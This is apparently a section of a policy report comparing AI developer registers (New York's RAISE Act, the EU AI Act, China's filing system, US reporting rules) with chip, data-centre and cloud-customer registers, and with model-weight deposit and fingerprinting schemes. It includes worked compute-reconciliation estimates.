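The middle column is needed to judge New York fairly. Before or when it releases a new frontier model, a developer must publish a transparency report with the release date, the languages and types of output the model supports, its intended uses and any general restrictions. A large developer must also summarise its assessments of catastrophic risk, their results and the role of outside evaluators in the report. It must send DIGIT a confidential summary of any assessment of the risks of using its models internally. These summaries are usually quarterly, and according to the National Law Review each is due within 30 days of the quarter's end.

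An official could therefore get a fairly good picture of a released model from its developer's website. For an unreleased model, the official would depend on a summary, and the developer largely chooses how detailed it is. The Act does not require the developer to report how much compute it used in either case. This omission is odd because the law's coverage depends on compute, and anyone copying New York's law should probably fix it first.

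McKernon and colleagues try to keep the burden on developers low. Their registry would mostly collect information that developers already have, without setting safety standards or requiring a licence. Developers could group related models into families and keep full entries only for the most capable model on each important measure. A company with thirty variants of one model would then not have to file thirty nearly identical entries. But a small variant with extra training in, say, virology might not get a full entry if a larger model in its family does better on every general test. The designer of a registry that allows families should therefore require a separate entry for any variant that does better than the rest of its family in a dangerous field.

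The two designs also take effect at different times. New York's prohibition covers large developers, not individual models, and applies as soon as they are developing a frontier model in the state. The 2024 proposal identifies the model, but only just before public release. A regime could combine the two by registering the company once, opening an entry for each model before its main training run, and requiring the developer to complete the entry before release. The initial entry might contain only planned compute, the start date and the location of the chips, because nobody has test results at that stage.

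McKernon and colleagues recommend a registry that is "pragmatically confidential and secure", run directly by government with little outsourcing. New York's register needs less secrecy because its statements contain little of commercial value. It would need more if it included the architecture and training data of every frontier model.

### Making customers check the register

The 2024 proposal is most ambitious in its enforcement. McKernon and colleagues would require third parties to check that a frontier model is registered before using it. They would also fine non-compliant developers a percentage of annual turnover, but they regard the loss of customers as the main incentive to comply. At an illustrative 1 per cent, a developer with $20 billion in revenue would pay $200 million, whereas New York's daily penalty would total $365,000 over a year.

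New York has no clear equivalent. Its prohibition applies to the developer, so a New York bank that buys access to an unregistered developer's model probably breaks no rule. The bank also couldn't look up a particular model, because the public list includes only developers.

For a ban on using unregistered models to work, each model needs a public registration number that buyers can look up. The regime also needs a rule for how much a developer can change a model before it needs a new number. For open weights, which a customer may download from an unrelated website, the register should also include a fingerprint so that the customer can check that the copy matches the entry. Customers also need a grace period when a registration lapses. Otherwise, if a developer forgot to renew its entry, a hospital that relies on the model would have to switch off a working system immediately.

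The ban would have little effect on a developer with no outside customers. It would also burden small businesses, which would have to check models they reach through several layers of other companies' software. Requiring the cloud service or hosting site to check models instead would cover most of the same use with far fewer checks.

### Notification in the European Union

The EU has no general register of frontier developers. It relies on the two-week notification duty described earlier, which Article 52 of the AI Act applies to each model that meets the test for systemic risk. A provider will often have to give notice before training finishes.

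The notification must include the information needed to show that the model meets the test. The provider can also argue that the model is an exception and poses no systemic risk despite its training compute. If the Commission rejects the argument, the model keeps its classification and the provider keeps the heavier duties, including testing the model, reducing systemic risks, reporting serious incidents and protecting the model against theft. The Act requires the Commission to publish and update a list of models with this classification, subject to the protection of trade secrets.

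The day after a notification arrives, the Commission can begin examining the claim and ask the provider for its technical documentation. The documentation covers much of what McKernon and colleagues would put in a registry, such as the architecture, number of parameters, training data and compute. Under the Act's timetable, the Commission's enforcement powers began in August 2026. The Commission can then evaluate a model through its public interface or by other means, including access to source code, and require a provider to restrict, withdraw or recall the model if necessary. It can also fine a provider up to 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

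Notification does not let the Commission veto a release, and its force comes from the Commission's other powers. The developer keeps the detailed file until the Commission requests it, so fewer trade secrets accumulate in one government system. This could cause delays in an emergency, because an official who needs the file must request it and wait for an answer. Listing contacts, as in New York's regime, would help, and a European notification form could easily include them.

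### Filing in China

China has by far the largest filing system of those compared here. Unlike the others, it covers online services that can influence public opinion. Rules from 2022 require some of these services to file details of their recommendation algorithms with the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator. The *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services*, in force since August 2023, extended this requirement to public generative services with the same kind of influence and added a security assessment. A separate filing process for providers of large models developed under these measures.

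1. The provider tests its model against official technical guidance. The version issued in February 2024 calls for a bank of at least 2,000 test questions and expects at least 90 per cent of sampled answers to be acceptable.
2. It submits a safety assessment to the regulator's provincial office, along with material such as its blocked keywords, its test questions and an account of its training data.
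3. Officials review the documents and test the service themselves. The provincial office then passes the case to the national regulator.
4. If the national regulator accepts the filing, it publishes the names of the service and the provider together with a filing number.

A provider is expected to finish this process before offering the service to the public, so the filing works much like a licence. On the day after the documents arrive, officials can test the model with their own questions, demand changes and withhold the filing number. New York's DIGIT does not have these powers when it receives a disclosure statement.

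The regulator counted 302 filed services at the end of 2024, 238 of them added that year, and 346 by the end of March 2025. At that quarter's pace, the total would exceed 600 by the end of 2026. These figures are not a count of frontier models, because a bank or publisher that adapts a modest model for a public chatbot may need its own filing, while a company that trains an enormous model and uses it only internally falls outside the measures. The test questions mostly concern content that the authorities consider illegal or politically harmful, so an accepted filing is weak evidence about the risks of biological weapons or loss of control.

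China has something close to the customer check that McKernon and colleagues propose. An application that uses an already filed model can register through a simpler process with a local office, and must then show its users the model's name and filing number. This shows that a numbered public register can support checks on applications built on registered models. The method may not work as well in countries where app stores and hosting companies have less reason to fear the regulator.

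### The American reporting duty of 2023

President Biden's executive order of October 2023 required companies to report to the government if they were developing or intended to develop a model above the threshold. This requirement was based on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the president demand information from industry for national defence. Developers had to report their current and planned training and how they protected that work, who owned and held the weights and how they secured them, and the results of red-team tests, in which people try to make a model behave dangerously.

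These fields came closer to what a weight-deposit regime needs than anything in New York's statement, because an official would have learned about a planned training run before the model existed and, later, who possessed the finished weights.

In September 2024 the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security proposed a regular schedule for this duty. Every quarter, a company would tell the Bureau whether it was carrying out covered activity or planned to start within six months. The Bureau would then send questions, which the company would have to answer within 30 days, and it would have seven days to answer any follow-up. Officials could have sent questions about a particular training run the day after a notification arrived, but they could not have stopped the run.

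The question-and-answer method suits a fast-moving field, because officials can ask about a new training technique without amending a form. But it makes the regime less predictable for developers, and answers to different questions are hard to compare. Requiring the same core information from every developer, while letting officials ask further questions, would keep most of the flexibility.

The Department had not finished the rule when President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, and the draft never took effect. The duty depended on an executive order, which a new president could revoke on his first day in office. New York's register is set by statute, so it would be harder to remove, although Congress could still override it.

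### Federal proposals in 2026

In July 2026, Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran proposed a bill that would require covered developers to keep the technical ability to slow, suspend or shut down an AI system (Spangler, 2026, *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*). A developer could build this capability without filing anything. An authority that wanted to check compliance would still need to know which developers were covered, so a register would be a natural addition to the bill.

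Senators Hawley and Blumenthal, whose 2023 framework included both registration and licensing, introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act in September 2025, and it was still before Congress in 2026. The bill would create a testing programme in the Department of Energy and forbid developers to deploy an advanced system unless they took part and supplied information about the system on request. The programme would produce a list of developers and models as a by-product, but the condition on deployment makes it closer to licensing than to New York's kind of registration.

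The Trump administration has moved in the other direction. Its December 2025 order called for a "minimally burdensome" national framework and announced a task force to challenge state laws that conflict with it. A White House official told Spangler that a patchwork of state laws would undermine American innovation. A federal register that replaced the state filings would address this complaint better than no register would, but the administration has shown little interest in one.

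### Keeping entries current and true

The interval between updates limits how out of date an entry can become. Suppose a developer makes one important change at a random time and reports it only at the next scheduled renewal. The change would go unreported for an average of one year under New York's two-year cycle, three months under the twice-yearly confirmation that McKernon and colleagues propose, and about six weeks under the Commerce Department's quarterly schedule. New York also requires an earlier renewal after a material change, but a developer that overlooks this duty may not notice until the two years are up.

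Calendar deadlines alone are a clumsy way to keep a register current. A developer with nothing to report still has to confirm that, while one that starts an enormous training run the day after filing can wait months to report it. It makes more sense to require updates when events that officials care about occur, such as the start of a covered run, a release, a change of owner or a theft of weights, with a scheduled confirmation as a backstop.

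False entries are harder to deal with, because an office can check some fields much more easily than others. It can confirm an address in minutes and most owners in a few days. For technical fields, it helps to ask for several facts that should agree. If a developer reports a model with 300 billion active parameters, 20 trillion training tokens and 9 × 10^24 FLOP of training compute, the formula from the first section gives 6 × (3 × 10^11) × (2 × 10^13) = 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP, four times the reported figure. The mistake may be innocent, for example if a clerk entered the total number of parameters instead of the active ones. An official can spot the discrepancy without visiting a data centre, but only if the register collects parameter and token counts as well as compute.

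This won't catch a developer that falsifies all three numbers consistently, but cloud companies' records and inspections can help. McKernon and colleagues cite the US register of laboratories that hold dangerous pathogens and toxins, where officials confirm the filings through inspections and run background checks on key people. The RAISE Act doesn't give DIGIT a comparable power to inspect frontier developers.

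The law also has to distinguish lies from mistakes. New York prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, but exempts statements made in good faith that were reasonable in the circumstances. Section 1428 has no such exemption for false information in a disclosure statement. However, DIGIT can charge the daily penalty only after notice and a hearing, and the penalty grows for each day the developer fails to correct the information. This gives an honest developer a reason to fix errors quickly, but it also means that a developer that lied deliberately faces only a small penalty if it corrects the information promptly. The designers of a register might therefore add a fixed penalty for knowing falsehoods.

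### Protecting secrets and avoiding duplicates

A registry with detailed entries on every frontier model would attract spies and rival companies. Descriptions of how each developer protects its weights would be especially useful to a thief. The first protection is to leave out details that officials don't need. An entry can record which security standard a developer follows and the date of its last audit, without including a diagram of its network.

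New York exempts incident reports and reports on the risks of internal use from its public-records law, and it requires DIGIT to restrict internal-use reports to authorised staff. Developers may redact the published documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. They must describe and justify each redaction as far as those concerns allow, and keep the unredacted version for five years. DIGIT doesn't automatically hold that version, but a later investigator can look for it.

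The public-records exemption refers to internal-use reports under section 1421, but the duty to send summaries of them to DIGIT is in section 1422. The legislature's intention seems clear enough, but someone requesting the documents could challenge the exemption in court. The exemption doesn't mention disclosure statements. If DIGIT added technical fields to the statement by rule, developers would want to know beforehand whether those fields were protected, and it would be sensible to put the fields in a separate confidential annex.

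Duplicate filings are already a problem for incident reports. New York requires a report within 72 hours, while California allows 15 days, as Infobae notes. Illinois has a similar law that also requires independent audits. New York's Act partly addresses the problem by letting DIGIT designate a federal reporting rule as equivalent to its own if it is at least as strict. Developers can then comply by following the federal rule and sending DIGIT copies of their reports. The Act also accepts information published in a system card, which many developers already release with a model, as a transparency report. It has no similar arrangement for the disclosure statement.

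Copying a form from one authority to another works only if both define the numbers in the same way, and the EU and New York define training compute differently. A shared form should therefore have separate lines for the compute used in the original training run, reinforcement learning, later modifications and the generation of synthetic training data. Each authority could then add up the lines that its own law counts. McKernon and colleagues want national registries to conform to international standards, and agreeing on these lines would be a practical first step.

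### An office that can read the filings

New York announced DIGIT's first full-time employee on 21 September 2026, about seven weeks before the portal opened. Spangler identifies him as Marc Gilman, formerly head of compliance at an AI security company, who will be deputy director in charge of implementing the Act. Department of Financial Services staff with experience in technology and cybersecurity were already preparing for the Act, and the state planned to hire more over the following weeks and months, according to WRFA's *AI Developers Required To Register With NYS, Follow Strict Guidelines*. On 17 November, the Attorney General announced a separate enforcement unit, which was still hiring.

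The number of documents should be manageable. Ten large developers would submit about ten disclosure statements every two years and 40 summaries of internal risk every year. A statement takes minutes to read, but judging whether a risk summary is plausible takes someone who understands how developers test models and what they might have left out, and developers pay such people very well. DIGIT will need this expertise even if no developer breaks a rule, because the Act requires it to report each year from 2028 on incidents and frontier safety and to recommend changes to the law.

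Governor Hochul also launched a research centre at Binghamton University, with $55 million in donations and capital, to test advanced models and help DIGIT review safety frameworks. Engadget's *New York will independently test AI models* reports that more than 80 scientists will contribute, but that the centre can study only what companies disclose publicly. The centre will therefore have no right to the confidential summaries that DIGIT receives, even though DIGIT will have few scientists of its own. The Act allows DIGIT to pass these summaries to "other governmental entities". It is unclear whether a centre at a state university counts as one, but DIGIT could settle that by rule before the first summaries arrive in 2027.

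## Registering chips, data centres and cloud customers

A developer's filing is easier to trust if it agrees with records that others keep about the developer's compute. The chipmaker knows how many chips it sold and to whom. The data centre's owner knows what is installed there and how much electricity it uses. A cloud company, which rents out computers over the internet, knows which customers used its chips and for how many hours. An authority could build a register from any of these records.

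| Register | A typical entry | Who files it | Who can check it | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chip owners | Serial number, type, owner, location, date of each sale | The chipmaker, then buyer and seller at each resale | Inspectors; the chipmaker, if the chip can identify itself remotely | Who uses the chip, and for what |
| Data centres | Location, operator, number of chips, total speed | The owner or operator | Inspectors; the electricity supplier | Whose work is running |
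| Cloud customers | Identity, owners, chip-hours, stated purpose | The cloud company | Auditors who read the bills | Developers that own their chips |

The measures in force in the United States by early December 2026 were narrower than any of these registers. They mostly concerned Chinese access to American chips and barely covered how American developers use chips.

### Chips and their owners

A directory of chip owners would work like a register of cars. The chipmaker would open an entry for each advanced chip, and buyer and seller would both confirm every resale. Otherwise, a seller could report a fake sale and keep the chips without having them listed under its name. Owners would also report chips that they scrap or lose, and a large batch of losses would be a reason to investigate. Anyone can copy a serial number, so a better identifier would be a secret key inside the chip that it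 uses to sign messages.

Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, proposes an international agreement that would start with unique identifiers and a chip registry, followed by random audits. In October 2024 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, asked the US Commerce Department for a registry of large aggregations of hardware (Chaudhry, 2024, *Request for Comment on BIS Rule*). The request was a comment on the Department's draft reporting rule, which never took effect.

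Congress has since taken up a smaller idea, tracking where chips are. The Chip Security Act, introduced in May 2025, would require exported chips to have a mechanism for tracking location or monitoring inventory. Chipmakers would also have to report credible information about diversion, according to Asianet Newsable's *US House panel passes Chip Security Act to curb semiconductor smuggling*. In early December 2026, Eastland reported in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* that congressional leaders had agreed to attach the act to the annual defence bill, which had not yet passed. The Chip Security Act would allow inspections, company attestations or "ping-based" signals, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Rep. Foster Chip-Tracking Mandates Were Feasible, Report Says* (2026).

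In a ping-based check, a server at a known location sends the chip a random number, and the chip signs it and sends it back. No signal travels faster than light, which covers about 300 kilometres in a millisecond. If the reply arrives within 10 milliseconds of the server sending the number, the chip is at most 1,500 kilometres away. An owner can delay the reply to make a chip look more distant but can't make it look closer.

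Hoefer (2025), in *Why Tracking The Location Of AI Chips Is a Mirage*, objects that owners can route pings through other networks or disable them. Rerouting does little to help a smuggler if the chip's key is secure, because the detour adds delay and the intermediate machine can't sign the message. Disabling the signal is a more serious problem, since the authority then knows only that the chip has stopped responding. A tracking law therefore needs a rule for chips that stop responding, such as treating them as missing until the owner produces them.

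Hoefer argues more persuasively that a chip's location is weak evidence of how it is used. A chip in Singapore might be serving an American company's regional customers or training a model for an intermediary with ties to China. Even an accurate directory of owners would reveal little about use if the owners rent out their chips.

The Semiconductor Industry Association has also disputed whether tracking is feasible, calling the mandates "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" in March 2026. Representative Bill Foster, a co-sponsor, says Nvidia's staff told him privately that the company could do it, though Nvidia did not confirm this. Around the start of December, Nvidia announced that it would require specialist AI cloud companies outside the US to use its Fleet Intelligence software, which can locate processors for government audits. That makes it hard to argue that tracking is impossible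 in a cooperative data centre, but smugglers have no reason to install the software.

### Data centres and large clusters

The US order of October 2023 required anyone who acquired, developed or possessed a sufficiently large cluster to report its existence, location and total computing power. The provisional threshold was 10^20 operations per second in one data centre, or about 100,000 H100s.

The draft rule of September 2024 would have put cluster reports on the same quarterly schedule as reports on models. AGORA's *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024) states that covered companies with nothing to report would have had to confirm this every quarter. That requirement was sensible because it would have let officials distinguish a company with no new cluster from one that forgot to file. The duty to report clusters ended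 with the order in January 2025.

A list of clusters shows the authority where to inspect, but not what the machines have been doing. Belfield proposes that auditors of the largest data centres should eventually receive detailed, anonymised usage reports, and that inspectors should check whether the reports match what they find on site. He describes a technique, proposed by Shavit in 2023, in which the auditor sends cryptographic puzzles to randomly chosen chips. A chip that is busy with something else won't answer in time, so the auditor learns that it is busy without seeing any of the customer's data. But most chips in a commercial data centre are busy for good reasons, so the result is useful only when compared with a list of declared jobs.

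Electricity use provides a cruder check. An H100 cluster draws about 1.25 kilowatts per chip before cooling, so 60,000 registered chips should draw about 75 megawatts. If the site draws 125 megawatts, the operator should have to explain the difference, even after allowing for cooling. Malaysia's trade minister has said that data centres there will have to disclose both their AI chip imports and their power use, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026).

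### Customers of cloud companies

"Know your customer" rules require banks to establish who their customers are before opening accounts. In *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*, Egan and Heim (2023) propose applying the same duty to companies that rent out large amounts of compute.

1. The government sets a threshold in total operations, initially at about the level used to train GPT-4. Belfield puts GPT-4 at 2 × 10^25 FLOP, which is about 14 million H100-hours at 40 per cent of peak speed.
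2. The cloud company converts each customer's chip-hours, which it already records for billing, into FLOP. It could set warnings at 50 and 80 per cent of the threshold.
3. Before a customer passes the threshold, the company verifies its registration, directors and beneficial owners, and asks what the compute is for. If the checks are unfinished when the customer reaches the threshold, it loses access.
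4. The company keeps the records and reports customers that match a government list of high-risk profiles. Examples include firms under sanctions, firms with unexplained funding and firms that request far more compute than current leading models need.

Because only high-risk customers are reported to the government, officials would never receive a complete list of large customers. This limited reporting may be enough for export controls. To check a register of models, the authority would also need the chip-hours of well-known, respectable developers, so a designer would have to change the fourth step.

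Egan and Heim take some warnings from the American rules that require banks to report transactions above $10,000. Regulators did not enforce the rules between 1972 and 1985, and few banks complied. Reports rose sharply after a $500,000 penalty against the Bank of Boston, but customers also became more evasive. People split large sums into smaller ones to stay below the threshold, a practice known as structuring.

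A developer could likewise split its compute among several providers to stay below the threshold with each. If it rents 30 per cent of the threshold from each of four cloud companies, it has 120 per cent in total, but none of the four has reached its first warning. The companies could compare customer lists, though competition law may restrict this. Egan and Heim suggest private set intersection, a cryptographic method that lets two companies find the customers they share without revealing the rest of their lists. If they all filed with one authority, it could add up the hours, provided it could recognise a customer under several company names.

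The scheme also relies on a cloud company to do the reporting, so it doesn't cover a developer such as xAI, which runs its own large cluster. Egan and Heim suggest that large companies might keep equivalent records on their own use, but outsiders would then lose much of the benefit of an independent source. A data-centre register would have to cover these developers.

In January 2024, the Commerce Department proposed a rule that would have required American cloud companies to identify their foreign customers and report the training of large models that could be used maliciously. According to Crowell & Moring's *Who I(aa)S Your Foreign Customer?* (2024), the proposal drew on a January 2021 order against malicious cyber activity and the 2023 AI order. In March 2025, AGORA's *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)* (2024) still listed it as not enacted.

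### The rule of November 2026

The Department has since used chip export rules to address the same problem. A January 2026 rule from its Bureau of Industry and Security requires companies applying to export certain chips to list remote users connected to China and seven other countries. A broader rule took effect on 19 November. Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) explains that a supplier now needs a licence if it knows that its chips will go to any data centre in the world that provides large amounts of compute to a company headquartered in China or another restricted country.

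The threshold is 12 million units of "total processing performance", an export-control measure that combines a chip's speed with the length of the numbers it handles. The Vanguard USA, citing TechCrunch, equates this with about 750 H100s. Running at 40 per cent of their peak speed, those chips would need more than ten years to perform 10^26 operations. The rule therefore covers customers much smaller than a frontier developer. Its threshold applies to the size of the service rather than the size of a training run.

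Suppliers must do much of the checking, including obtaining records of how the data centre checks its customers' ownership, as National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) describes. If the data centre refuses to provide them, the law presumes that the supplier knows of a prohibited use until the supplier resolves the doubt. The rule continues to apply after delivery. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) notes that an operator needs permission to switch its existing chips to serving a restricted customer above the threshold, even if it had no part in the original sale.

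These export controls are a licensing system backed by customer checks, and only a small part of them resembles registration. Exports to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil now need a licence, but US-headquartered recipients are exempt if the exporter files monthly reports. The controls would not record a San Francisco developer that rents 100,000 chips in Texas.

The Remote Access Security Act, which has passed the House, would go further on foreign access. It would let the Commerce Department require licences for remote access to chips if the use could pose a serious risk to national security or foreign policy (Kasanmascheff, 2026, *US Congress Eyes Defense Bill to Curb AI Chip Exports to China*). The Department would no longer have to rely on its power over shipments and transfers of the chips.

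### Matching compute to models

Take a data centre with 100,000 chips, each with a peak speed of 10^15 operations per second. At 40 per cent utilisation for 90 days, they perform:

100,000 × 10^15 × 0.4 × (90 × 86,400 seconds) ≈ 3.1 × 10^26 FLOP

That is enough to train three models at New York's threshold. The operator and its customers should be able to account for all of it as training, serving customers or idle time. An invented filing might look like this.

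| Declared use | FLOP | Evidence to compare |
|---|---|---|
| Final training run of a registered model | 1.0 × 10^26 | Parameters and tokens in the model register |
| Experiments and failed runs | 1.0 × 10^26 | Logs of each job |
| Answering customers | 0.6 × 10^26 | Customers' bills |
| Idle time, 15 per cent of the period | 0.47 × 10^26 | Electricity and maintenance records |
| Unexplained | 0.04 × 10^26 | |

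The idle row shows the work the chips would have done if they had been busy. If the registered model has 200 billion active parameters and its developer trained it on 83 trillion tokens, the formula from the first section gives 10^26 FLOP, so the two registers agree. Answering customers takes two operations per parameter per token instead of the formula's six, so the third row corresponds to 150 trillion tokens, which an auditor can compare with the number of tokens the developer billed. The unexplained remainder, 4 × 10^24, is below the EU's threshold for systemic risk.

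The comparison also works in the other direction. Suppose a developer registers a model that took 2 × 10^26 FLOP over 90 days, but the compute register lists only 20,000 chips for that developer. In that time, those chips could have performed about 6 × 10^25 FLOP at 40 per cent utilisation, or 9 × 10^25 at 60 per cent. The developer must have used chips missing from the register or overstated the model's compute.

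Experiments make it hard to check a developer's compute use against its registered models. Egan and Heim note that total use during development could be two to four times the compute of the final run. A developer with one registered model of 10^26 FLOP could therefore plausibly explain total use of anywhere from 2 × 10^26 to 4 × 10^26 FLOP. That range is wide enough to hide a second model of the same size. An authority can narrow it by requiring developers to list separately every job above, say, 10^24 FLOP, whether or not they regard the result as a model.

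### How much can go unexplained

Officials rarely know utilisation exactly. In this example, each percentage point equals about 8 × 10^24 FLOP. An operator that reported 40 per cent when its chips ran at 45 could hide 4 × 10^25 FLOP, four times the EU's threshold.

The split between training and serving customers is just as easy to get wrong. Chips often achieve a smaller share of their peak speed when serving customers, because they spend more time waiting for data from memory. Suppose a developer reports that it served customers at 20 per cent of peak when it actually reached 40. The 0.6 × 10^26 FLOP in the table would appear to need 83 million chip-hours, when it needed only 42 million. The spare 42 million hours are enough for a training run of 6 × 10^25 FLOP.

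| What the authority is unsure about | Training that could be hidden in 90 days |
|---|---|
| Utilisation, by 1 percentage point | 8 × 10^24 FLOP |
| Utilisation, by 5 points | 4 × 10^25 |
| Utilisation, by 20 points | 1.6 × 10^26 |
| Whether a third of customer service was really training | 2 × 10^25 |
| Whether service ran at 20 or 40 per cent of peak | 6 × 10^25 |

An official who assumes 40 per cent utilisation, knowing only that it usually falls between 20 and 60, could be wrong by 20 points. These errors can also add up. With such poor information, reconciliation would reveal a hidden training run only if it were enormous. With utilisation measured to within a point and a reliable breakdown by use, it could reveal a hidden run at the EU's threshold.

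The amounts of compute grow with the number of chips, but the legal thresholds are fixed. For an operator with a million chips, one percentage point of utilisation equals 8 × 10^25 FLOP. Reconciling each cluster separately and at short intervals would help, because a secret run concentrated in one building would stand out against that building's total, though a run spread thinly over the whole fleet would not.

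Technical measurements could help show what the chips were doing. Egan and Heim suggest starting with the kind of cluster a customer orders and how its chips are connected. They also propose research into network traffic, which may distinguish training a model from running it for users. Reinforcement learning will be harder to classify because the model spends much of its training time generating answers to learn from, and it also generates answers for users.

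### Chips and sites that nobody declared

Reconciliation does not help with chips that never enter the register. Most public evidence on smuggling comes from individual cases. Mangalorean's *Chips smuggling bill clears US Senate* cites a statement from Senator Mike Rounds's office that reports had identified at least eight Chinese networks with transactions above $100 million each. In March 2026 the Justice Department charged three people with conspiring to smuggle chips worth billions of dollars to China, according to Asianet Newsable.

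Eight smuggling networks at $100 million or more each make at least $800 million. At an illustrative $40,000 per chip, that would buy 20,000 chips, which could perform about 2.5 × 10^26 operations in a year at 40 per cent utilisation. Smugglers' mark-ups and the cost of the surrounding servers would lower the number of chips. The total covers only reported smuggling, so it can't show what share investigators miss. It suggests that the chips missing from a register could be enough to train a frontier model if one buyer collected them.

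Large data centres are harder to hide than chips, but inspectors would have many to check. Egan and Heim cite an estimate that between 335 and 1,325 data centres worldwide have a capacity above 10 megawatts. Only a minority contain AI chips, and the exact number is unknown. Ignoring cooling, a 10-megawatt site could power about 8,000 H100s at 1.25 kilowatts each. Those chips could pass the EU's threshold within 90 days and New York's in about a year.

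If inspectors visited 100 of these data centres at random each year, an undeclared AI cluster in one of them would have a 30 per cent chance of a visit on the lower estimate and under 8 per cent on the higher one. Inspectors would do better to start with sites that use a lot of power but report no AI chips. They would also have to recognise the chips, and they would need a legal right to enter, which American officials don't have in most of the world.

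Relying on insiders may be the cheaper way to find a hidden site, since somebody has to install and maintain the machines. The Stop Stealing Our Chips Act, which has passed the Senate, would give people who report illegal exports 10 to 30 per cent of the fines collected. The bill covers only export violations, so an employee who reported an undeclared training run on legally bought chips would receive nothing. A register's designer could offer similar rewards for reporting false filings.

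### Privacy, cost and clouds abroad

Cloud companies promise customers that they won't look at their work, and some offer "confidential computing", which technically prevents them from doing so. Egan and Heim reply that a provider needs only the number of chip-hours, the type of chip and how the chips are connected, all of which it already knows. This reply works well for a scheme that identifies large customers, but less well for reconciliation, which also requires knowing how much computing went to training and how much to other uses. Customers might eventually be able to prove what their chips did without revealing data or code, but Egan and Heim treat such proofs as a subject for research. Until they work, an authority will have to rely on job logs and audits, which are more intrusive.

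Banks' checks on customers are expensive. Egan and Heim cite an estimate that financial-crime compliance in the US cost $40.7 billion in 2022. They expect the burden on cloud providers to be low because very few customers buy enough compute to train a frontier model, and those customers usually negotiate with sales staff anyway. This is plausible at their threshold, but less so at the November rule's threshold of 750 chips, because many more customers rent that many.

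The Internet Infrastructure Coalition (i2Coalition), an industry group, argued in *Comments of Internet Infrastructure Coalition* (2024) for a cheaper arrangement in which providers could rely on customers' own certifications about the models they train. But if providers only pass on what developers tell them, the compute register will just repeat the developers' claims in the model register. A reasonable compromise would accept the customer's word about the purpose of the work but require providers to report chip-hours from their own billing records.

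A developer might also divide a training run among many sites, each too small to report. Egan and Heim point out that developers prefer one large cluster because the chips have to exchange data quickly. Advances in distributed training could remove this obstacle, and Belfield accepts that they would weaken the case for his proposals. The November rule counts data centres together if they share resources or balance work as a unified whole, and a cluster register could copy that test. The register should probably also add up everything one customer rents, since sites that exchange data only occasionally might not count as linked.

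Customers who dislike the checks could move to foreign clouds. Egan and Heim regard this as a real danger if the US acts alone, and propose an international body like the Financial Action Task Force, which sets standards against money laundering. Most large data centres belonged to American technology companies when they wrote, and American export rules still apply to the chips when they are used in foreign data centres. The November rule relies on this authority, but a data centre that ignores it mainly risks losing future supplies, which matters less to an operator that already has enough chips or can buy Chinese ones.

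## Depositing model weights

Registers of models and chips hold information about a model but no copy of it. If a developer reports a trillion-parameter model and the cloud company's bills match, officials know that someone trained a model of about that size. They can't tell whether the model that customers use today is the one that testers examined last month. If the developer deletes the model after an accident, officials have nothing to examine. Depositing the weights could fill both gaps. There are four main designs, in rising order of intrusion.

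| Design | What it proves | What the authority can do after an incident | What remains out of reach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fingerprint filed with the register | Whether two sets of weights are identical | Check whether the weights it receives are the registered ones | What the model can do; any model the developer has deleted |
| Weights kept by the developer, open to inspection | How the model behaves on the day of the visit | Test the version involved, if the developer kept it | Weights that the developer deleted or won't produce |
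| Encrypted copy with a divided key | That a copy of the registered model exists elsewhere, if someone checked it before sealing | Test the copy once enough key-holders agree | A quick start; safety from a government that can compel the key-holders |
| Full copy held by a custodian | What the model can do, at any time | Start testing at once, without the developer's help | The developer's own copies, which keep running |

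None of the laws in the previous sections requires developers to deposit weights. Among the bills described so far, the U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*, from Hawley and Blumenthal, comes closest. It lists weights, code and training data among the materials that developers may have to supply on request. Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI* reports that the duty would apply above 10^26 operations. The bill would not require a standing deposit, so a developer that had already deleted the weights would have nothing to supply.

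Private contracts might go further. According to *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), developers that give outside assessors access usually do so under individual contracts whose terms the public rarely sees. One of these contracts could therefore include a deposit clause without outsiders knowing.

### From the tested model to the deployed one

To make a fingerprint, the developer runs the weights through a hash function, which turns a file of any length into a short string. A common one, SHA-256, produces 64 characters whether the file is a page of text or a frontier model. The same file always gives the same string, changing one parameter gives a completely different string, and nobody knows a practical way to find two files that share one. A register could use it like this:

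1. The developer computes the fingerprint of the finished weights, in an agreed order and number format, and files it.
2. Testers compute the fingerprint of the weights they receive and compare it with the register before they start.
3. The developer logs which fingerprint was running on which servers, and when.
4. Inspectors pick servers at random, compute the fingerprint of the weights in use, and compare it with the register and the log.
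5. After an incident, investigators use the log to find which version was running at the time.

The log is easy to forget, but without it investigators may have a list of thirty registered versions and no way to tell which one caused the harm.

Developers often round a model's weights to shorter numbers so that it runs faster. This changes the model's behaviour only slightly but gives the weights a completely different fingerprint, so a mismatch shows that the weights differ without proving that anyone has cheated. The register should let developers file a rounded version with a reference to its parent. Developers should also file fingerprints of the model's instructions, safety filters and tools, because the same weights can behave differently when these change.

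Customers who use a model over the internet can't compute anything from its weights. *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice* (Luck, Franzese-McLaughlin et al., 2026) describes a cryptographic alternative. The company publishes a commitment, which works like a fingerprint with random data mixed in so that it reveals nothing about the model. With each answer, the company supplies a zero-knowledge proof, which shows the customer, without revealing the weights, that the committed model produced the answer. These proofs have been too slow for the largest models, so random inspections are more practical for now.

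### When a certified model fails in use

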